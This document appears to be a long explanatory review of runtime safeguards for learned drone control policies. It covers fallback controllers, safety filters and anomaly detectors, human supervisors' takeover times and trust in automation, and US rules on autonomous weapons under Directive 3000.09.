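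Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall 12 metres away. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop, and the monitor checks ten times a second. If the policy commands a constant speed, the drone will be 11 metres away at the next check and can still stop, so the policy keeps control. If the policy commands an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone will be 10.98 metres away at the next check, moving at 10.5 metres per second, and will need 11.03 metres to stop. The fallback therefore has to take over now, although braking now would leave 2 metres to spare.

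Engineers can work out R in advance or have the monitor simulate the fallback during the flight. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used the second approach for a simulated pendulum in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Their monitor computed one step under the policy's command and then up to 100 steps under the fallback. If any of those steps broke the limit, the fallback took control.

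The fallback does not need to be capable of the policy's task, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. A controller that can only brake and hover may be enough. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that returns control to the policy once the system is safe and stable. The rule for returning control needs some margin, or the drone may immediately head for the wall again and switch back and forth between controllers.

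A command filter changes the policy's command as little as possible instead of replacing it:

minimise ‖a − π(o)‖² over all commands a that keep the drone within its limits

A barrier function usually supplies the condition that the command a must satisfy. Suppose the policy commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared forwards and 3 to the left, but the wall ahead requires braking at 4. The filter brakes at 4 and keeps the leftward acceleration of 3, while a simple braking fallback would abandon the turn. Filters therefore tend to disturb the mission less at each intervention, but they start correcting earlier than Simplex, which waits until the last moment.

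### Twelve years of automatic pull-ups

The best-documented safeguard of this kind, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots. It pulls a fighter up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first case, it recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes how it rescued a trainee who had lost consciousness under high acceleration.

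The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes a later case. DefenceTalk reported an early projection that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, and it has already saved more people than that. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

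Air Combat Command also lists a requirement that Auto GCAS "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". An unnecessary pull-up would spoil a low attack run, and pilots who had experienced several might switch the system off. Acting late avoids most nuisance activations but leaves little room for error in the predicted path.

This record supports the general idea better than it supports any safeguard for a combat drone. A combat drone may face opponents that move and try to deceive it, whereas the ground is fixed and pulling up is almost always the right response to it. A count of saves also leaves out nuisance activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

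The X-62A is the modified F-16 that flew dogfights under learned agents. According to The Air Current, its safeguard monitors more than 200 limits, and engineers proved it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when the aircraft received its AI hardware. The safeguard's flight record therefore still applies after the policy is retrained.

This advantage has limits. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set a filter's safety margin from flights under one simulated policy, to cover the errors in the filter's model. With other trained policies, the same margin covered between 0.3 and 95 per cent of those errors, because each policy took the system into different states. A team that retrains its policy should therefore at least check that the safeguard's margins still hold.

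### Flights with and without a safeguard

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, put a command filter around a policy that steers a four-rotor drone by depth images. They tested it in eight simulated obstacle courses, with 50 flights per course at each speed:

| Target speed | Success, policy alone | Success, with filter |
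|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter acted in about 13 per cent of steps and took an average of 0.09 milliseconds, so it added almost no delay. But at 9 metres per second the drone still failed in more than half of its flights, even though the filter is supposed to choose only from a "provably safe set" of commands. Such a proof assumes that the drone sees the obstacle and can carry out the correction in time. With moving obstacles, which training had not included, the drone succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from outside the camera's view.

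In real indoor flights at 7 metres per second, the drone completed nine out of ten runs through one of the two most cluttered courses and eight out of ten through the other. The baseline in these flights was a conventional planner, so the results do not show how much the filter contributed.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested a much weaker policy in simulated forests, flying the same 180 missions with and without a safeguard:

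| Outcome | Policy alone | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

This safeguard keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds after the camera has seen them, limits movement in directions the camera cannot see, and backs the drone away along its own path when it gets too close to something. It greatly reduced crashes but slowed many flights so much that they ran out of time. The drones that timed out had reached a median of 71 per cent of their waypoints. A delivery company would much rather have a late drone than a wrecked one, but on a reconnaissance mission with a deadline the two may be almost equally bad.

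Lee also recorded which system was flying the drone at each crash. In 36 pilot missions with the first version of the safeguard, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the safeguard was in control. As it moved the drone away from some trees, it hit others beside or behind the camera. Lee slowed the retreat and applied the same distance limits to it as to the policy's commands. With the second version, the drone crashed nine times, seven of them while the safeguard was in control. Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable by the time the safeguard took over. Still, engineers need to test the safeguard as thoroughly as the policy, starting from the awkward positions in which it will take control.

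A safeguard can also prevent every collision without getting the drone to its goal. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) put a filter around an untrained network. In simulated mazes, every flight hit a wall without the filter and none did with it, but none of the filtered flights reached the goal.

Trained policies can get stuck as well. In one maze, the filter reduced the policy's command to zero at a bend and the drone stopped. The sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network repeated its command and the filter cancelled it again. The policy had no memory that might have led it to change its command. Similarly, in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real drone with a filter received a constant command to fly forwards, passed several obstacles, and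 then hovered at a dead end.

According to *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), there may be no command that satisfies the filter's conditions when the drone cannot accelerate strongly enough. In the paper's simulations, the drone cleared obstacles by at most a millimetre more than the required distance, which leaves almost no margin for sensor errors. In the hardware test in *FastBridge* (2026), the filter found a permitted command in all but one of 4,092 steps, and the drone came no closer than 17 centimetres to an obstacle. However, the test's four flights without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent.

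A filter enforces only the limits its designers give it. In the *Koopman* simulations, one filtered policy flew a quadrotor without breaking any enforced limit, but broke other limits in 12.6 per cent of steps. The researchers withdrew an earlier figure, a 96.8 per cent reduction in violations, after discovering that some test flights had started outside the permitted angles and that the path often required the drone to exceed its speed limit. Anyone comparing safeguards should therefore check that a perfect controller could complete the test without breaking any limits.

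### Training with the safeguard and flying without it

Designers can also keep the safeguard on during training, which prevents crashes while the policy learns, but the policy may come to depend on it. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated teams of three drones with a safety filter and then removed it. Drones trained with a standard learning method collided in 98.3 per cent of test flights.

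Suppose the policy commands full speed towards a wall and the filter brakes instead. The drone survives and the reward is good, so training reinforces the full-speed command. Many different commands lead to the same corrected action, so training gives the policy no signal about which of them were dangerous. The filter also keeps the drones out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

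To address both causes, Gadipudi and colleagues trained the policy on the corrected commands that the drones had actually carried out. They also invented near-collision states, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to imitate those responses. The resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated flights without a filter, with each drone sensing only its surroundings. In 17 of 18 flights with small real quadrotors, every drone reached its goal without contact, although a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions and a computer on the ground ran the policy.

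Policies trained with a safeguard sometimes come to depend on it. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, Hamilton and colleagues found that success fell from 92 to 34 per cent when they removed the safeguard. With a small penalty for each intervention during training, the drop was smaller, from 73 to 46 per cent. In a three-dimensional version of the task, policies trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the safeguard. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers, so a team has to test its own policy.

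Adding a filter after training can cause problems too. These are the numbers of successful flights out of 108 in the mazes of Findeisen and colleagues:

| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without, filter added | Trained without, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

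Only the policy trained on 10,000 examples with the filter hit any walls, and it did so in six flights with the filter off. All the other unsuccessful flights ran out of time. Adding the filter only after training made the drone get stuck more often when the policy had been trained on few examples, but not when it had been trained on more.

The simplest solution is to train with the filter and keep it on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that the policy's dependence on the filter then does no harm, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) finds that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. This is sensible as long as the filter works, but if damage or jamming cuts off its obstacle data, the policy must fly alone in the conditions it has practiced least. Testers should therefore include flights with the filter off, at least in simulation.

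### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can easily compare a distance or a tilt with a limit. It is harder to tell that the policy is receiving inputs unlike those in its training. Detectors for this compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. There are several common scores:

- **Ensemble disagreement.** Designers train several networks on the same data from different random starting numbers. The networks usually agree on familiar inputs and give more varied answers on unfamiliar ones, so the score is the spread of their answers.
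- **Reconstruction error.** A network learns to compress each observation into a few numbers and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar observations well, so a large difference ‖o − ô‖ between the original o and the rebuilt ô suggests something new.
- **Prediction error.** A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the command. A drone that has lost part of a propeller will not move as predicted. This score can detect a change in the physics, but only after the change has affected the drone's motion.

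*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules about normal flight with a vote among five statistical models. In simulation, the detector caught an average of 93.84 per cent of anomalies across six types of fault, and over 99 per cent for heavy wind and various sensor faults. These results are useful for known kinds of trouble, but they do not show how well the detector would recognise problems its designers had not anticipated.

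Lee's results are less encouraging. The drone carried an ensemble of five predictors and was supposed to brake when they disagreed strongly. Lee traced 27 crashes in flights without the main safeguard, and this detector was not active in the last second before any of them. The policy mostly repeated its own previous command, which is a fault even in familiar surroundings, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs was the wrong tool. The predictors also shared the network that processes the camera image, so if that network makes a strange image look ordinary, all five can agree on a wrong prediction.

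False alarms add up quickly because the detector checks so often. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and gives one false alarm per 1,000 checks:

10 × 3,600 = 36,000 checks an hour

36,000 / 1,000 = 36 false alarms an hour

If the drone hovers for 5 seconds after each false alarm, it spends 3 minutes of every hour hovering unnecessarily. If checks were independent, only about one ten-minute flight in 400 would have no false alarms. To average one false alarm in ten hours, the safeguard could raise no more than one per 360,000 checks.

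Designers could require three alarms in a row before the safeguard overrides the policy. If the checks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in a billion checks, or once in nearly 28,000 hours. But three images taken within a fifth of a second are almost the same, so whatever causes a false alarm in the first will probably cause one in the others, and the improvement would be much smaller. During the extra fifth of a second, a drone flying at 40 metres per second also travels another 8 metres.

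### When the policy and the monitor fail together

The strongest reason to doubt these safeguards is that the event that makes the policy fail may also make the safeguard fail. In the braking example, the monitor's calculation was based on an undamaged drone, which could slow down at 5 metres per second squared. If a damaged rotor reduces this to 4, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop, so a fallback that starts braking 10 metres from the wall will let the drone hit it at about 4.5 metres per second. Similarly, in one of Findeisen and colleagues' tests, a gust pushed some drones out of their safe region even though every command had satisfied the filter.

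False sensor readings are worse because they can mislead both the policy and the monitor if both rely on the same satellite position. A second copy of the monitor would not help, since it would use the same false position. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that affect all copies, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. For example, the policy could use a camera and satellite navigation, while the monitor uses a small radar.

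Even then, a few shared failures can make it much more likely that the policy and the monitor fail together. If each fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a shared cause, such as an electrical fault, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

The trusted software can also have faults of its own. A YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's prototype drone wingmen, crashed in April 2026. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the manufacturer's president attributed the crash to a fault in a newly designed autopilot. A new fallback controller therefore needs its own test record before anyone treats it as trusted.

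### Fallbacks in combat

In civil flight, a drone in trouble can usually hover, land or return home. Each of these can be dangerous near an enemy:

| Fallback | What it needs | Danger in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A good estimate of its own movement | Makes the drone an easy target |
| Land | Clear ground nearby | The enemy may capture the drone and its software |
| Return home | Navigation and enough energy | May lead the enemy to the crew |
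| Climb | Spare thrust | May expose the drone to radar |

The capture of a drone can do more harm than the loss of the aircraft, since an enemy could use its software to train an adversary against the policy. The drone could also hand control to a human, but only if the radio link is working.

Whether a drone should respond to an alarm depends on how dangerous the fallback is, so the same detector can make a drone safer in training but more likely to be lost in war. Suppose the detector with 36 false alarms an hour also raises one real alarm an hour, and the policy loses the drone in half of the real cases if it continues. Only one alarm in 37 is real, so ignoring an alarm carries a 1.35 per cent risk of losing the drone. The drone should hover if hovering carries a 0.1 per cent risk, as it might on a training range, but keep flying if hovering over enemy troops carries a 5 per cent risk.

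A partial answer is to give the drone several fallbacks and let the mission determine their order. Over friendly territory it might land, while behind enemy lines it might drop behind a hill and continue at low speed. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) demonstrates part of this on a real drone in a civil setting. When the system's monitor raises an alarm, it plans a route to a roof where the drone can land while avoiding hazards such as heat or construction work. A military version would need information about enemy positions, which is often missing or out of date.

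Commanders could also set the limits for each mission. A minimum height of 50 metres is sensible on a training flight, but might keep a drone in view of enemy radar. The X-62 team has tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaching limits set by its users, according to Aerospace Testing International. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. For a drone, such a check could reject an otherwise safe detour that would use the battery power needed to get home.

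More options also mean more testing. Four fallbacks and five sets of limits make 20 combinations. Each combination would need 29 flights without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than one time in ten. That would take 580 flights in all, and the rule that chooses between the fallbacks would still need its own tests.

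## Experiments on operators' trust and reaction time

Setting the limits for a mission is one of the few jobs that a fast policy leaves to people. The racing policy in *MonoRace* issues 500 commands a second, so nobody can approve them one at a time. People can still take part in three ways:

- A limit-setter decides before the flight where the drone may go, what it may do on its own and which fallbacks it should use.
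- A supervisor watches during the flight and can take over, call the drone back or change its limits.
- A reviewer studies the records afterwards and decides whether the policy should fly again, and under what limits.

Each of them has to judge how far to trust the policy. Only the supervisor has to do so within seconds.

### Regaining control

Much of the evidence on takeover times comes from self-driving cars that prompt the driver to take over when they meet something they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake by more than 10 per cent. The last column shows how far a drone at 40 metres per second would fly in the same time.

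| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,143 takeovers reported by four car makers | 1.14 s | 46 m |
| 520 cases from published studies | 2.72 s | 109 m |
| Young drivers, urgent request, light traffic | 2.58 s | 103 m |
| Young drivers, urgent request, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 141 m |
| Older drivers, reading, no urgency | 4.33 s | 173 m |

The car makers' figure is probably low because their test drivers were expecting trouble. Some drivers also take much longer than the average. In heavy traffic the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds, and if the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape, one driver in 20 takes more than 5.7 seconds, during which the drone would cover 228 metres. An earlier warning helps up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm.

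These times run from a request to the driver's first input, when the driver has only begun to recover. They also leave out the time needed to notice a problem when there is no request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that drivers often step in without one. A drone policy that has misjudged its situation may not raise an alarm either, so its supervisor must first notice that something is wrong.

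In an experiment by Casner and colleagues, eighteen pilots faced a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. They responded more slowly and made more mistakes when these events came as a surprise, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate surprise from startle, the sudden stress response to something loud or threatening. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator, with events such as a lightning strike or cargo breaking loose. Meanwhile they heard a series of numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect.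 The two experiments are compatible, since Casner's pilots had to deal with the event itself and Chen's reaction times came from a side task. The results suggest that a blaring alarm could slow a drone supervisor's decision.

### Long watches and several drones

The supervisor of a reliable policy has very little to do. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Recent studies of military automation seldom last long enough to show such a decline. In one experiment with Army aviators, described below, each trial took about five minutes.

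Commanders would also like one person to supervise several drones. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots can supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. Research at NASA's Langley centre suggests that the number one person can supervise is limited, according to Aerospace America.

The number of drones one person can supervise depends on whether the drones need help at the same time. Suppose each drone needs 20 seconds of attention six times an hour. Four drones then take up 8 minutes of the supervisor's hour, and 20 drones take up 40. But if a jammer affects all four at once, the last one waits a minute and flies 2.4 kilometres at 40 metres per second. With 20 drones, the last one waits more than six minutes. Drones running the same network in the same place are likely to need help at the same time, so an experiment that spreads the problems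 out evenly will make supervision look easier than it is.

The supervisor also has to find the right drone on the display before helping it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) use eye tracking to time this search as the number of drones grows. This measure is useful because search time adds directly to reaction time.

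### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for automation bias and algorithm aversion among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

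People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high rate doesn't necessarily indicate bias.

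In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined good and bad AI advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

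Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect, because the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and had chosen a military career.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This would be a serious problem if true, but the number of trials makes me doubt it. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count nearly all of them, including those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

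### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units operating the highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the incidents to a mix of human and machine failures.

Official reviews criticised how the Army had divided the work between the Patriot's crews and its automated system. According to MIT Technology Review's account of findings by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005), the operating procedure was largely automatic and crews were trained to trust it. The board wanted crews to play a larger part in choosing targets. SpaceNews reported that the board also found that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that crews could not combine the Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. A crew member who doubted the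 system would therefore have had little information to check it against.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), controllers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board also judged the Patriot largely successful and credited it with destroying eight, perhaps nine, Iraqi missiles. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft among eleven targets. A hypothetical example shows how a good system can produce such a record. If a system recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes one in 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile, then 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft will produce about 10 correct missile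 reports and 10 false ones. Half of the reports are wrong, so a crew that trusts them because the system rarely misses a missile will be badly misled.

*Not by widgets alone*, published in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. Both would help, but more human control is not always safer. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

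### Trust that matches reliability

The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews needed warranted trust, which is confidence that rises and falls with the system's measured reliability in the conditions at hand. An average is not enough. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98 per cent of flights with a clear satellite signal and 58 per cent of flights under jamming, and a fifth of all flights meet jamming. Its overall success rate is

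0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90 per cent

A supervisor who is always 90 per cent confident in the policy is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little in clear conditions and far too much under jamming.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether pilots adjust their use of automation to its reliability. Seventeen Army aviators handled four cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer and could hand any of them to automation. The automation was 90 per cent reliable in half of the trials and 70 per cent reliable in the other half, but the aviators used it at similar rates in both. Their answers to questionnaires about trust did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high.

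This may be better judgement than it looks, because a busy pilot can reasonably hand over a task to automation that is right 70 per cent of the time if the alternative is to neglect the task. With only 17 participants and five-minute trials, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. Its clearer lesson is that armed forces should not rely on questionnaires to find out whether crews will use a system properly.

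Researchers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also put learned agents into the X-62A, tried to measure trust from pilots' behaviour. SoarTech led the first phase, with partners including Collins Aerospace and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), by researchers from Iowa and Collins, describes such measurements in real flight. Nine pilots managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in dogfights. The researchers recorded how often the pilots switched the agent off, how often they looked up to check it, and how hard they were working.

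The researchers combined several measures because a pilot who rarely checks the agent may trust it or may be too busy with the other task. They left the question of whether each pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right to later work. Answering it requires knowing how reliable the agent was in each situation.

In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School rated an agent's decisions in dogfights. Their ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent, which is encouraging because trust should depend on conditions. But the ratings are still opinions, and to check them, researchers would have to compare them with how often the agent made a dangerous or losing move at each level of difficulty.

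### Explanations, confidence displays and training

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested whether explaining what the automation is doing improves trust. They had 24 Army aviators do a similar set of computer tasks. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or did not, and the automation either asked before taking over a task or took it over without asking. Every aviator tried all four combinations.

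| Design choice | Workload | Understanding of the situation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing reasons | Higher (η² = 0.35) | Lower (η² = 0.29) | No significant change |
| Asking first | No significant change | Higher (η² = 0.58) | Higher (η² = 0.34) |

η² is roughly the share of the variation that the design choice accounts for, so these effects are large. Reading the explanations apparently took attention that the aviators needed for their tasks. Explanations may be more useful to the limit-setter and the reviewer, who have time to read them.

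A policy that must react in milliseconds cannot wait for approval. The nearest equivalent is for the person who sets the drone's limits to approve a class of reactions in advance, such as any dodge that stays above 50 metres. This experiment did not test whether advance approval has the same benefits as asking at the time.

A display could instead show how confident the system is. McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that a decision aid helped pilots more when it continually updated its stated confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. In Lee's simulated forest flights, the uncertainty detector was inactive just before every crash that Lee traced, so a display based on it would have falsely reassured the supervisor.

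*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by Air Combat Evolution, tested a system that directly guides pilots in dividing their attention between the autonomy and their other work. During real combat manoeuvres in which the autonomy's control was only simulated, the system improved task performance, lowered workload and increased trust. Better performance and lower workload are clear benefits, but more trust is a benefit only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

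The evidence on training is also incomplete. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and it is a sensible response to the description. But the experiment chose right and wrong advice at random, so this adviser was wrong just as often as the one described as still in training. Crews trained to give weight to test results therefore need results from the conditions they will face.

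### From experiments to combat

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. West Point offered cadets bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey. The aviators in Vogl's experiment had slept for an average of 7.6 hours and had avoided alcohol for a day, and crews in a war can seldom count on that much rest. The car drivers had no enemy trying to deceive them. The Air Combat Evolution pilots were in real aircraft but knew that the opponent would not shoot.

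I expect the direction of most of these results to carry over to drone supervision better than their size. Heavy traffic slows drivers down, and a crowded battlefield will probably slow supervisors too, but that doesn't justify setting a drone's warning time at 3.52 seconds. Professional crews may respond faster than ordinary drivers because they have practised, or more slowly because they are tired and have more to check. The results on trust are less likely to carry over, since people may treat advice differently when a mistake could kill someone.

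An opponent can also manipulate the supervisor's trust. It might jam a drone harmlessly every night until the crew stops responding to the alarms, then attack during the next alarm. None of these experiments included such manipulation.

A military exercise could come closer to real conditions. Crews would supervise drones for whole shifts, with an opposing team free to jam and deceive them, and testers would add rare failures without warning. The testers would first measure how often the policy fails in each condition, so they could see whether crews intervened more often where it was less reliable.

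## What military approval requires and how a case for trust is built

Exercises against an opposing team could supply much of the evidence a military needs, but someone still has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. In the United States, the rules for that decision depend mainly on whether the drone is armed and who chooses its targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still steer itself, so a missile that homes in on a chosen tank is semi-autonomous.

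Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon whose behaviour they understand, and the directive doesn't require anyone to control it manually.

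The testing rules require tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must break off or ask an operator. The definition of failure also includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a manufacturer can't excuse a bad reaction by saying that nobody foresaw the circumstances.

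However, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds. It also defines "minimizing failure" narrowly, as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Reviewers must also consider reliability more broadly, but they could not determine from the text whether losing one drone in 20 is acceptable.

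Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress must then receive the reasons and the expected duration within 30 days, under a measure summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

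Outsiders know little about how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers.

The scrutiny required after a change depends on the size of the change. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. For smaller changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Retraining a policy to attack a new class of vehicle would probably require a new review. It is less clear what should happen when engineers retrain a policy for the same task and all its weights change.

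The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This is sensible when an enemy adapts, but a rapid update is useful only if retesting is also rapid.

### When a reaction only steers the aircraft

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The same learned policy can therefore fall under different rules on different drones:

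| Drone and policy | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone that dodges or reroutes | Outside the directive |
| Armed drone that reroutes, with an operator selecting every target | Weapons testing, but no senior review |
| Attack drone that steers itself into an operator's chosen target | Weapons testing, but no senior review |
| Armed drone that also selects and attacks targets itself | Weapons testing and senior review, unless an exemption applies |

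An unarmed drone still has to meet the military's ordinary safety and purchasing rules. But this directive does not require anyone to show that its learned reactions will work against an adaptive opponent, even if a brigade depends on the drone's images.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. This makes sense, since moving the choice from the drone to a server does not make it less important. One sentence in the proposal would go further, covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Read literally, this might include a policy that only moves a reconnaissance camera, because somebody could later use the pictures to aim artillery. A rule based on selecting or ranking targets would be easier to apply.

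### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, although the department may have changed its policy without announcing it.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A policy can be reliable but not very robust, as MAVEN's simulated flights with a badly weakened rotor showed. An updated directive that required evidence of both would be an improvement for fast-reaction policies.

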